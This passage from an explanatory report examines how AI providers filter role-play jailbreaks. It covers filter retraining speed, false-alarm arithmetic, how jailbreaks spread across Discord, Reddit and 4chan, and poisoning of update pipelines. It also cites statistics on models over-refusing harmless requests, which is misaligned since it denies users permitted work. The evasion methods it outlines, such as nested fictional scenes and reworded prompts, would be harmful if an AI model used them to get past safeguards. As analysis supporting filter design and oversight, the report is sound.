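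The less similar attacks behind the 15-fold figure were altered versions of the same six strategies, for instance with a different kind of invented scene or a different code. The figure therefore applies to users who modify a blocked jailbreak, as DAN's users did, rather than to users who invent a new strategy. The bookshop's filter might learn to block jailbreaks that use wedding toasts after seeing a single one that uses a eulogy, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that it would also learn to block ones that use crosswords.

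Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the low rate of unnecessary refusals may be partly due to the filter's familiarity with the test data. They measured the rate on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and used messages from the same collection to train the filter.

They say that to use the method in practice, the provider has to find new jailbreaks before many people misuse them and have procedures for testing and releasing updates quickly. Individual failures also have to be fairly harmless, because someone has to get an answer before the provider can learn from it. A love scene that gets past the filter for a few days on a service for adults may do no harm, but one detailed answer about a weapon might do a great deal, unless the person needs many more answers to use it.

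### Hours to retrain, days or weeks to respond

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes another trial of the method. The company took about 16,000 prompts from the people who had attacked its Constitutional Classifiers and divided the prompts by date. Training on variants of the earlier prompts cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. This is a more realistic test than using altered versions of six known strategies, because the later prompts came from people trying hard to find new approaches. But those people had never faced the retrained filter, so the trial can't show how quickly they would have found a way past it.

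Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to create the new filter and one or two hours to evaluate it. Deployment sometimes took days longer. The retrained filter also flagged 21.5% of a set of advanced but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9% before. Anthropic's plan allowed 1 to 10 days to adjust a filter, and weeks or months to address attacks that required a new kind of defence.

Sangfor's experience is more directly about role-play. From April to June 2026, the company used a largely automated system to update its commercial filter. An update took about 16 hours, or 24 if it needed a further stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. Of the 16 hours, staff spent about two confirming the new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. Language models then took about five hours to write 4,000 harmful and harmless variants, checking and selecting them took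 three, and training took six. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats and failed on one in a language that the variant-writing models handled poorly.

Role-play was one of the threats. The old filter caught 97.4% of harmful role-play messages but wrongly flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 97.7% and wrongly flagged 1.7%. Sangfor's system had generated both harmful and harmless role-play, and kept every example that the old filter misclassified or classified with low confidence. Most of these were harmless, so training focused on the old filter's main fault, which was flagging harmless messages. The new filter also did better on DeepInception, the published method that nests fictional scenes, though Sangfor had not trained it on that method. The results cover only single messages and replies, so they don't show whether the filter can detect a story that gradually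 turns into a forbidden request.

Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before anyone notices a threat and the review before a release. The company learns of new jailbreaks from customers, its own testers, research papers and security forums. To find harmful subjects that nobody has reported, it also measures how far each message is from the filter's training data:

s(x) = average of (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))) over the ten nearest training messages x′

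Here φ turns a message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos is close to 1 when two messages have similar meanings. A high score therefore indicates an unfamiliar subject. Staff review unfamiliar messages only after at least 30 similar ones have accumulated, which avoids many false alarms but delays the discovery of anything rare.

Other providers' accounts suggest that a complete response often takes days or weeks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which the British government's AI Security Institute attacked the company's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week from May to August 2025. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to retrain parts of its filters. OpenAI also reports fixing a security flaw in ChatGPT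 Agent, rather than a filter, within one business day.

In May 2025, Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak for its weapons filters would be publicly available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. In its February 2026 risk report, the company said it knew of no such public jailbreak since then. It had learned of others privately, from paid testers and outside experts, and said these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It had fixed all but the most recent, but gave no figures for how long the fixes took.

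Anthropic's response to the government order against Fable 5 shows that a provider may accept more false alarms to update a filter quickly. The order came on 12 June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Those 18 days included discussions and outside testing, so the retraining may have taken much less time.

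A provider can tighten a filter quickly by making it block more doubtful messages. Anthropic calls the harmless requests it knowingly blocks a "safety margin", and it can adjust the margin's size. Allowing harmless requests again can take longer. When Anthropic wanted Fable 5's very broad biology filter to allow more legitimate work, it spent several weeks rewriting the rules in detail, consulting experts, producing new training data, and retraining and checking the filter. Filters on role-play may likewise become stricter quickly and take much longer to become accurate again.

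Deployment can fail even when the filter works. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic regularly sends the same test prompts to each cloud service that offers its models and checks that the filters block the same content.

### Protecting the update process

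*Rapid Poison* (2026) found that attackers can corrupt a filter's update process so that the new version blocks harmless messages or lets forbidden ones through. The researchers tested two safeguards. The first, a language model that screened incoming examples before the update system used them, missed about 10% of the corrupted examples and wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine ones. The second generated variants of the examples with a model trained to ignore any instructions hidden in them, and it prevented the corruption completely in the one setting tested. But the researchers used fixed attacks, and they expect that an attacker who adapted to the safeguard could do better.

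Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat before an update begins, partly to keep corrupted examples out. It also trains every version from the same original model instead of from the previous filter, so it can discard a bad update and its data without carrying the damage into the next one. The human check takes about two hours per update, a small part of the total, so a provider that removed it would save little time and lose one of its main protections.

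## What does filtering cost people who role-play within the rules?

Even if a filter wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in a hundred, most of its flags may be wrong. Evasion is rare compared with ordinary use, so one percent of innocent conversations can be more than all the conversations that involve evasion.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose the bookshop's chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations, and in 5,000 of them the customer uses a fictional scene to find out a book's ending. The filter catches 95% of these, or 4,750. The other 995,000 conversations are innocent. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter flags 9,950 of them, so only about 32% of its flags are right. At 0.1%, it flags 995 innocent conversations, and about 83% of its flags are right.

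These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how common evasion is. With 500 evasive conversations instead of 5,000, only about a third of the conversations flagged by even the filter with the 0.1% rate would be evasive.

The assumption that the filter still catches 95% of evasion after the improvement is also optimistic. The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the score at which the filter flags a conversation, which makes it miss more evasion. The last row of the table shows the result if the catch rate falls to 80%.

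| Evasion caught | False positive rate | Evasive conversations missed | Innocent conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 250 | 9,950 | 32% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 250 | 995 | 83% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 995 | 80% |

Some filters have wrongly flagged far more than 1% of harmless requests in tests. Xin and colleagues found that LlamaGuard caught 96% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones. At those rates, only about 7% of its flags at the bookshop would be correct. That figure is probably too low, because the harmless requests in their test were deliberately tricky.

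An average false positive rate also doesn't show which users get interrupted. If 100,000 of the bookshop's innocent conversations are role-play, and all 9,950 false alarms fall on them, the filter interrupts one innocent role-play in ten. A customer who role-plays every evening would be interrupted about three times a month, even though the shop's overall false positive rate is 1%. Sangfor's filter was an extreme case, flagging most harmless role-play before its 2026 update.

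### What blocked writers describe

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied both providers' moderation rules and users' experience of them. They first read the policies of 14 generative AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney. Only five clearly explained how a user could appeal without taking legal action. Most of the available appeals were for restricted accounts, so they didn't help someone whose story had been cut off.

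The researchers then searched Reddit for words such as "censor", "filter" and "refuse". They found 5,185 posts, kept the 1,123 that concerned moderation in general or the blocking of creative work, and analysed a random 130 of those along with 3,839 comments. The posts covered six tools, and users of all six complained that moderation ignored the creative context, for example by treating fantasy battles as violence or romance as sexual content. Users of five tools said harmless prompts were blocked. For all six tools, the posts also included examples of moderation stopping material that clearly broke the rules, and users of three said they were glad of it.

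The study is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes filters make than of how often they make them. The complaint came up for five of six tools, but that doesn't show how common it was, and the search words would naturally find people with a grievance. Many of the examples concern pictures. One user could not request a portrait because the word "headshot" set off the filter. The study also left out Character.AI because that tool is designed for role-play.

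For some people, the effects lasted beyond the blocked request. One person received so many warnings that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using the tool. Another waited five months for OpenAI to restore an account. In a University of Chicago article about the study, Gao said that moderation's technical limits and vague explanations had "hampered the users' creativity and sense of agency".

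Comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) had similar trouble with dark material. One could not get help with it because the chatbot responded as if the comedian were suicidal. Another saw little need for the filter, since a writer can leave out whatever is bad. That is reasonable for a professional drafting jokes, but less so for role-play, where the user reads each line as it arrives.

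*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* found similar frustration among young users of Character.AI. Some deliberately sought dark, emotional scenes, but the filters could not distinguish pretend intent from literal intent. The same users complained that characters ignored their boundaries, so a filter can block scenes users want and still allow ones they don't.

### Filters tested on film and television

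Age ratings provide an outside standard for checking filters. If broadcasters consider a story suitable for 14-year-olds, there is arguably little reason for a general chatbot's filter to block it.

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, tested OpenAI's moderation service in late 2023 on 100 popular American television shows. They found real scripts for 81 of the shows, and the service flagged 69% of them. It flagged half of those rated TV-PG, which warns only that a show may not suit younger children. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from synopses of 1,392 episodes. GPT-3.5's versions set off the service 18.6% of the time and GPT-4's did so 17.2% of the time, mostly for violence.

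The 69% counts whole scripts, so it is not the chance that a filter would interrupt any one message in a story. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the prompt used for the generated ones had produced an average of 576 words in a pilot test, so a real script had many more chances to set off the filter. The flagging rate also varied by genre. Among the GPT-3.5 scripts, with age rating and other genres held constant, the rate was 22 percentage points higher for scripts labeled horror and 17 points higher for those labeled crime. Mystery was the only genre with a significantly lower rate, by 8 points. The bookshop's customers might therefore have less trouble with a mystery than with a crime story.

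Chatbots may also tone down a story without refusing to write it, and a count of blocked messages would miss this. In the experiment, the most detailed synopses set off the filter more often than the scripts that GPT-4 wrote from them, so GPT-4 may have made the episodes milder. Users in the Chicago study likewise complained of bland, relentlessly positive writing.

A later audit, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024), tested more filters, five in all. It used a test set from OpenAI and plot summaries of films and television episodes, counting those rated PG-13, TV-14 or lower as acceptable. On this combined material, the false positive rate was 3% for OpenAI's service, 6% for LlamaGuard and 8% for Anthropic's Claude using a published moderation prompt. On a separate collection made up mainly of online comments,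 the rates were 20%, 20% and 60% respectively.

The researchers read 50 of each system's mistakes on the plots and related texts. Among OpenAI's mistakes, 29 involved violence and 25 involved sexual content, with some overlap. Among LlamaGuard's, 34 fitted none of the researchers' categories, and the plots it had flagged seemed largely harmless. Errors also varied with the group a text was about. Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of the acceptable texts about men, and several systems were more likely to flag stories about disability as self-harm. Stories about different groups also have different plots, so the researchers could not attribute the whole gap to the groups.

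For role-play, 3% to 8% is probably an underestimate, because a plot summary only has to mention that someone poisoned a guest, while players may want to act out the scene.

### Newer models and harmless requests

A model can also refuse a harmless request without any separate filter, which researchers call over-refusal. Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, using 7,664 prompts from ten public tests. These newer models had largely stopped over-refusing on the older tests, but they refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer test of harmless prompts that look dangerous. For Claude Opus 5, a separate filter blocked some prompts and the model itself refused others.

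Refusal rates are much lower on text that wasn't chosen to look alarming. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a system that regularly asks models to repeat passages about social issues. They refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time, and GPT-5 flagged less than the older GPT-4.1.

Neither test used fiction. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) comes a little closer, because it gave models personas from different social groups and had them label text. The models wrongly refused 14.68% of the time when judging whether text was offensive, but only 1.37% of the time when judging whether one sentence followed from another. On the offensiveness task, the rate ranged from zero for some models to 87.36% for the worst. A persona alone therefore seems to cause few refusals when the task is bland, but that may not hold for fiction with darker content,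 such as thrillers.

### Do strict filters turn users into evaders?

Some people start evading filters after being wrongly blocked. Gao and colleagues found people who discussed using jailbreaks to get round false alarms. The British survey by Grosse and Ebert also included such people, but the most common motives it recorded were curiosity and entertainment, which a more accurate filter would not remove.

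If users retried one in ten of the bookshop's 9,950 wrongly flagged conversations with a workaround, evasive conversations would rise by about a fifth. These users would be using jailbreaks to ask for permitted scenes, and a filter trained on their messages might learn to block more such scenes. No study has measured how often users turn to workarounds after being wrongly flagged, so the one-in-ten rate is only an illustration.

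Other blocked users move to a less restrictive service. *Technically Love* analysed 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people described their own romances with chatbots. Several posters had left a platform but kept using AI companions. Kieserman and colleagues suggest that heavy restrictions on Character.AI could push people towards less regulated sites, but they inferred this from complaints rather than observing anyone move.

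In Fabes, 955 of 5,504 posts, about 17%, fell into a category that covered moves between services, comparisons of services, changes in a chatbot's personality and lapses in its memory. The share of posts mainly about switching services must therefore be smaller, and people also switch for reasons unrelated to filters.

For *Character Flaws*, the network analysis company Graphika studied communities more directly involved in the contest. It collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight Reddit communities between August 2024 and January 2025, and used software to group them by meaning. Two of the five resulting themes were recommendations of platforms with fewer restrictions and advice on getting past filters. Both topics are clearly established, but one of the eight communities was for people leaving Character.AI and another was about using it without a filter, so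 the themes can't show how common these interests are among users in general.

Some members of these communities run open models on their own computers. They don't need jailbreaks, because they can alter the model itself. This takes skill, and Graphika also found novices who relied on other people's advice and ready-made settings. A user who succeeds is no longer subject to a provider's filters, but also loses any protection the provider offered.

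The best evidence of users moving is still the rush to NovelAI's Discord server in 2021, but people who joined the server did not necessarily leave AI Dungeon. A proper measurement would follow the same users before and after a filter changed, and compare them with users of a service that had changed nothing. None of these studies did so. Strict filters fairly clearly drive some people away and lead others to learn how to evade them, but the numbers could be small or large.

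### The provider's case for caution

A provider can reasonably accept thousands of false alarms, because a missed evasion can do much more harm than a false alarm. In the table above, moving from the first row to the last spares 8,955 innocent conversations and lets 750 more evasive ones through, or about 12 false alarms avoided for each additional miss. The bookshop should keep the stricter setting only if it considers a leaked ending more than 12 times as bad as interrupting an innocent customer, which seems doubtful. Any responsible provider would set the ratio far higher for a reply that helps someone abuse a child or build a weapon.

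Proebsting and colleagues, who audited wrongful blocking, accept that companies have legitimate reasons to err on the side of caution, since chatbots have contributed to real harm. Graphika documented one problem in January 2025, when its analysts identified more than 10,000 chatbots on five character platforms that presented sexualised minors or offered role-play involving them. Nearly all were on Chub AI. The analysts counted characters, so the figure doesn't show how many people used them.

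They also found characters that urged people with eating disorders to starve themselves. In these cases the role-play itself is harmful, so a filter that looked only for dangerous facts would miss it. Violent extremist characters were much rarer, with no more than 50 on any of the five platforms.

Anthropic appears to give very high weight to blocking harmful requests in biology, even when that means refusing harmless ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of trials with harmless biological research prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. The harmless group contained only 12 prompts, each tried five times, so the exact rates are uncertain. But Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all trials in the test, which suggests the difference comes largely from the companies' choices.

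The argument for caution has to be made separately for each rule. It can justify many false alarms about weapons or child abuse, but it does little to justify the same strictness towards sword fights, or towards love scenes, which some services let adults turn on. False alarms can also weaken protection by delaying the review of serious conversations. If the bookshop's staff read every flagged conversation at the 1% setting, about two-thirds of what they read would be innocent customers' private stories.

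## Do private forums speed the spread of new evasion methods?

The best data, which cover 2023, suggest that private forums may slow the spread of new evasion methods, despite frequent claims that they speed it up. One family of jailbreaks that began on Discord took months to reach public sites, and members had asked one another not to post it on those sites. A private forum may still help its members improve a method faster, or use it for longer before the provider learns of it.

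### Improvement, spread and survival

Suppose a book club of 300 people has a private Discord server. One member discovers that the bookshop's chatbot, which is meant to withhold spoilers, will name a novel's murderer if asked to write a eulogy for the inspector. Within a week, other members have reworded the request so that it works more often. Four months later, somebody mentions it on Reddit, where thousands of people copy it, and the shop notices five days after that.

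The private server did not speed the spread of the method, although its members benefited from the privacy. They improved the method quickly, but it reached outsiders slowly and kept working for about four months before the shop knew of it. On a public forum, the eulogy might have reached thousands of people on the first day and the shop on the second.

Researchers have tracked when real jailbreaks moved between sites, but they have hardly measured how fast groups improve a method. Usually only the provider knows when it first learned of a particular method.

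### What could help members improve a method

Quick feedback is the most obvious advantage of working in a group. Because a chatbot's answers vary, a single try proves little. Suppose a change of wording raises the eulogy's success rate from 30% to 60%. A customer who tries each version once will see only the new one succeed 42% of the time. In 46% of cases both versions will succeed or both will fail, and in the remaining 12% only the old one will succeed. If 20 members each try both versions and add up their results, the new one will have more successes over 95% of the time.

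People can also pool results in public, as JailbreakChat users did by voting on prompts. Fortune (2023) reported that Alex Albert, who ran a similar open website, also had a newsletter on jailbreaking with several thousand followers. To Vima's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), a Greek newspaper article about chatbot jailbreakers, mentions HackAPrompt, a public contest that some large AI companies helped to fund and that drew 30,000 people within a year. Fast feedback therefore needs a crowd or a scoreboard, neither of which has to be private.

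Feedback mattered because many shared prompts didn't work. Emma Stevens, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, recalls that early jailbreak prompts were largely unverified and often failed (*New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, covering the year to July 2026). Shen and colleagues found that the comments under a jailbreak were often about whether it worked.

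Trust is harder to establish in public forums. People who know one another may be more willing to share a prompt that only partly works, or to admit that last week's has stopped working. A stranger selling a jailbreak has an incentive to exaggerate. When the security company ZeroFox found people offering jailbreaks for Claude models on a Telegram channel, its *Flash Report* could describe the jailbreaks only as alleged.

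The 2023 collection contains one hint that trust made a difference. Discord accounts that shared jailbreaks posted 2.56 of them on average, while those that shared ordinary prompts posted 2.21. Shen and colleagues suggest that this may be because Discord is closed. The contrast with Reddit is larger, since accounts that shared jailbreaks there posted only about 1.2 each, calculated from the researchers' counts. But people who join a channel devoted to prompts are probably keener than the average Reddit user, whether or not the channel is private. A few enthusiasts can also raise the average a good deal. On one Discord server, three accounts posted all 61 jailbreaks.

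### A few experienced members and many novices

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in 2023, 632 (79%) shared only one. The 28 accounts that kept sharing them for more than 100 days averaged nine each, so about 3.5% of the accounts supplied roughly 18% of the prompts.

The most prolific user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days between February and October 2023, or about one a week. They also joined discussions of strategy and moved quickly from the older ChatGPT model to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. A server with such a member has someone who remembers what failed before and can repair prompts that stop working.

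This does not show that Discord made this person faster. DAN, which users developed largely in the open, went from version 5.0 to version 6.0 in three days. The number of versions does not measure improvement either, because the researchers did not test whether the thirty-sixth prompt worked better than the first. In their own experiment, random typing errors were enough to restore prompts that OpenAI had disabled, so some successful refinements may have needed no skill.

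Ready-made templates let novices use what experienced members have worked out. Graphika's March 2025 research on role-play communities found people gathering anonymously on Discord servers, in specialised subreddits and on 4chan's technology message board. The groups that made explicit characters had formed around learning to get past safeguards. Members shared what they knew in posts and on plain-text sharing sites, and posted screenshots of successful conversations. They also held character-building competitions, took commissions and polled one another for ideas. Some characters had a jailbreak built in, so a novice who loaded one also got the evasion method.

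Publishing a template like this makes the difference in skill between novices and experienced users matter less until the provider blocks it. Novices who never understood why the template worked then can't repair it and have to wait for someone who can.

People don't need an invitation-only forum to share these methods, as Graphika's other communities show. Eating disorder and self-harm groups existed on social media long before chatbots, and they took up character-building early. They discussed how to make and use these characters mostly on X and Tumblr. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes something similar among "sovereign citizens", who believe that ordinary law does not bind them. On X and Telegram, they shared prompts and links to chatbot conversations, planned together how to get the answers they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

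By 2026 the work seems to have divided between sites. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports the findings of Open Measures, which tracks threats across fringe platforms:

| Site | Main role, according to Open Measures |
|---|---|
| 4chan | People discover jailbreaking methods and tools |
| Discord | People develop methods together |
| Telegram | People sell things |
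| X | People advertise, often with links to Discord |

Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the research, said that jailbreaking had grown from a niche interest into an ecosystem with "its own division of labor". He was less sure that X acts as a gateway to other places, and said this view was based more on his subjective interpretation than on data.

If the description is right, it counts against the usual claim that private forums speed the spread of new evasion methods. Members may well improve methods on Discord, but newcomers find them through 4chan and X, which anyone can read. A private server that never advertised would reach fewer novices and have fewer people reporting which methods had stopped working.

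### How long methods took to leave Discord

Shen and colleagues sorted their jailbreaks into 131 families and noted when each family first appeared on each site.

| Movement | Time taken |
|---|---|
| The basic DAN family, from one public subreddit to other subreddits or Discord | About a month |
| Jailbreaks in general, from Reddit or Discord to prompt-sharing websites (average) | 23 days |
| One Discord family, to prompt-sharing websites | 109 days |
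| The same Discord family, to Reddit | 142 days |

The 23-day average is counted from a jailbreak family's first appearance on either Reddit, which was public, or Discord, which people joined by invitation, so it doesn't compare private forums with public ones. It shows that jailbreaks tended to reach websites last, which would be true even if every jailbreak had begun in public.

The Discord family took nearly five times as long as average to reach the websites, and even longer to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, the researchers found members explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The researchers say that families from Discord generally took longer to spread, but they give figures only for this one.

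A jailbreak can spread slowly because it works poorly, not only because users keep it secret. About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families in two places over 42 days. Larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. The researchers attribute the difference to users passing on jailbreaks that work and forgetting those that don't. The Discord family seems to have worked, since it was one of the 11 largest, with prompts from 22 accounts. Yet it stayed in one place for 109 days, which is a long time for a method that people evidently wanted.

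The first recorded prompt in the family that users tried to hide dates from 3 April 2023 and the last from 9 September, 159 days later. The family reached the websites on about day 109 and Reddit on about day 142, so the record ends only about 17 days after it appeared on Reddit. Publicity may have ended its use, if OpenAI saw the prompts there and blocked them. But members may equally have stopped guarding a method that was already failing, or got bored with it. The date of the last prompt in a collection also doesn't establish when a method stopped working. And the basic DAN family lasted 276 days, even though it was on a public subreddit from its first recorded day.

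Methods can spread into private groups as well as out of them. In the collection, DAN appeared first on a subreddit about writing better prompts and later in private groups.

In late 2023, the sharing of jailbreaks moved towards the open web. Until August, Reddit and Discord together supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks collected each month. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. Two of the newest large families of jailbreaks appeared only on FlowGPT, a site where users could publish prompts for anyone to find. People there had begun to package jailbreaks with models as ready-to-use services, and they increasingly used the forums to promote them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the important activity was moving into private groups, although a collection of this kind would miss jailbreaks shared only in groups the collectors couldn't access.

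### What secrecy hides from a provider

A private forum hides discussion of a method, but the provider can still see the method in use because every message goes to its own servers. If the 300 members of the book club each request one eulogy a day, the bookshop receives 300 unusual requests for eulogies on the first day, whether or not it can read the club's Discord server.

Secrecy protects a method well from a provider that learns about jailbreaks by reading forums, but much less well from one that examines its own logs. At Sangfor, 30 similar unfamiliar messages are enough to trigger a staff review. If the shop used the same threshold, the eulogies would pass it within hours, provided the software recognised them as both unusual and alike. A secret group would be harder to detect if it varied its wording or worked on a character platform, where funerals, confessions and deathbed scenes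 are common.

Posting a jailbreak publicly doesn't guarantee that the provider will block it. Shen and colleagues found five jailbreaks that got answers to more than 95% of forbidden questions on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest had been online for over 240 days, and OpenAI could have read it at any time. The company may have known about it but found it hard to block without harming ordinary role-play, or it may have had more urgent work.

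AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to a model's developer. The channels that exist usually require a broad promise of confidentiality. A well-meaning person who finds a jailbreak may instead post it publicly or keep it among friends, and the developer hears of it late or by accident.

The size of a group pulls in two directions. More members means more feedback, but also more people who might talk. If each of n members has the same small chance p of leaking a method on any day, and they act independently, the chance that somebody leaks it that day is

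1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is one in 10,000. A group of 30 then has about a 0.3% chance of a leak each day and keeps the secret for most of a year on average. For the book club's 300 members, the chance is about 3% a day, and the secret lasts 34 days on average. For a group of 9,000, it is 59% a day, and the secret will probably be out by the second evening.

To Vima describes a group of almost 9,000 jailbreakers who share and discuss techniques, run by David McCarthy from San José in California. A method that all of them knew would probably not stay secret for long. It could leak even if no member was careless, because people who break chatbots for fun often also do it for providers for pay, or know someone who does. Valen Tagliabue, who won the HackAPrompt contest, spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic on the limits of Claude.

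In practice, some members are more likely to leak methods than others, and a group can share its best methods only with an inner circle. That would protect the secret, but the group would lose the feedback that made its large membership useful.

### Many users briefly or few users for months

To judge which kind of forum does more damage, a provider has to combine how many people use a method with how long they have it. One simple measure is the user-day, which is one person with access to a working method for one day.

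| Case | Users | Days | User-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public method, blocked quickly | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 |
| Private method | 300 | 120 | 36,000 |
| Private method that then becomes public | 300, then 10,000 | 120, then 5 | 86,000 |
| Public method, not blocked for months | 10,000 | 240 | 2,400,000 |

In the first two rows, the public method produces more use, even though the private one lasts 24 times as long. The private method would draw level if it survived for 167 days instead of 120. The 10,000 users of the public method also wouldn't all start on the first day. If their number rose steadily from zero to 10,000 over the five days, the public method would produce only 25,000 user-days, fewer than the private one.

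The third row is closest to the Discord family of 2023, which was private first and public afterwards. The private period adds to the public one without shortening it. If a group keeps a method secret for four months and it then gets out, the provider is no better off unless it found the method in its logs during those months and has a fix ready.

The figure in the last row is far larger than the others because the provider responds late. A public method that nobody blocks has more effect than one that is blocked quickly or kept secret, and the jailbreak that stayed online for over 240 days shows that such delays can happen. For most content rules, how fast the provider responds probably matters more than where users first discussed the method.

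User-days don't measure what people do with the access. Ten thousand customers who want the ending of a detective novel may do less harm than one fraudster, and a small private group could contain a higher proportion of people with a serious purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, tries to separate severity from likelihood in a draft scale that it published for comment. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale covers jailbreaks useful for cyberattacks and scores each from zero to three on four points. Two points measure severity, based on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do and how many kinds of attack it works for. The other two measure likelihood, based on how easy the jailbreak is to discover and to use. A jailbreak known only to a closed group might score low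 for ease of discovery and high for everything else. Once somebody turns it into a template, it becomes easier to use.

### The forums that researchers can enter

Nearly all of this evidence comes from groups that are public or easy to join. Shen and colleagues searched a public directory of Discord servers for "ChatGPT", looked at the 20 servers with the most members and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts. Those servers were private in that visitors needed an invitation link, but the directory was there to help people find one. OpenAI's staff could have joined as easily as the researchers did. Graphika also used only publicly available material, including public Discord servers and archived 4chan posts.

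The bias could go in either direction. Small, closed groups may be better at keeping secrets than the six servers were, in which case 109 days is an underestimate of how long a method can stay hidden. Or they may be mostly idle, with too few members to test anything properly. Researchers can date only the methods that eventually left a closed group, because the others would not appear in any collection.

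Security companies do monitor some less accessible forums. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that Bitsight analyzed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Jailbreaking was still the most discussed AI topic there, and mentions of it grew by about three quarters, compared with 45% for AI in general. These figures count all mentions, so they could be high even if most posters were complaining that nothing works any more.

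Such counts can also fall for misleading reasons. Mentions of ransomware on the same forums dropped by 49%, and Bitsight thinks part of the drop came from takedowns and from criminals moving to closed channels. Discussion of jailbreaks could also move to closed channels, and the counts would then fall because it had become harder to observe. Stevens's research found jailbreak activity in direct messages as well as on forums, Telegram and the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders see direct messages only if a participant shares them.

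Meanwhile, the more skilled members of the underground forums were turning to models they could download and run on rented servers. Some Chinese- and Russian-language boards ranked models by how readily they complied with requests. Much of the most expert discussion may therefore soon have little to do with evading filters on commercial chatbots.

A proper test of the common claim would compare methods of similar quality, some developed in public and some in private. For each new version, it would record the success rate, the date an outsider first used it and the date the provider first detected it. Researchers might be able to collect the success rates and dates of first use, though it would take time. The detection dates are in the providers' logs, and no provider has published them broken down by where a method came from.

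### Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the largest public forum on the subject. The forum had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected data from it in 2023. It had more than 229,000 when it was banned, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb, which reported that members got no warning. The ban notice cited Reddit's Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of the site.

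The notice didn't explain what the members had done. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a Reddit thread, apparently in the same subreddit, where people exchanged ways of getting Google's Gemini to undress women in photographs. After Wired alerted Reddit, the company removed a request and the resulting picture. A spokesperson cited the sitewide rule against nonconsensual intimate images and said Reddit had banned the subreddit. If that thread contributed to the ban, the reason was harm to particular women and had little to do with jailbreaking itself.

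Other sites were tightening their rules around the same time. X announced terms, effective 15 January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking and allow it to close violators' accounts. According to PiunikaWeb, GitHub was also removing collections of prompts.

It is unclear where the 229,000 Reddit users went after the ban. PiunikaWeb reported, without giving numbers, that displaced users were filling up Discord servers and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single owner could remove them. Counts of Discord server members before and after the ban would help show how many moved, though many people presumably belonged to both places already, and others will have lost interest.

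The number of members may matter less than how many of them posted jailbreaks. In the 2023 collection, 183 accounts had posted the subreddit's jailbreaks, about 1.4% of its members at the time. If the proportion was similar in 2025, around 3,100 people were supplying methods to the rest. They could quickly move to a few Discord servers and keep improving their prompts much as before, but the other 226,000 would lose the easiest place to copy those prompts. The ban would then have slowed the spread of new methods far more than their development. OpenAI and Google would also have lost a public page where they could read many of those methods on the day users posted them.

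## What can providers do besides filtering?

After Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, jailbreaks were harder to find but no riskier to use. Providers can make using them riskier by closing accounts or going to court. They can also pay people to report jailbreaks, or allow some of what evaders want so that fewer people have a reason to evade the filters.

### Linking one user's attempts

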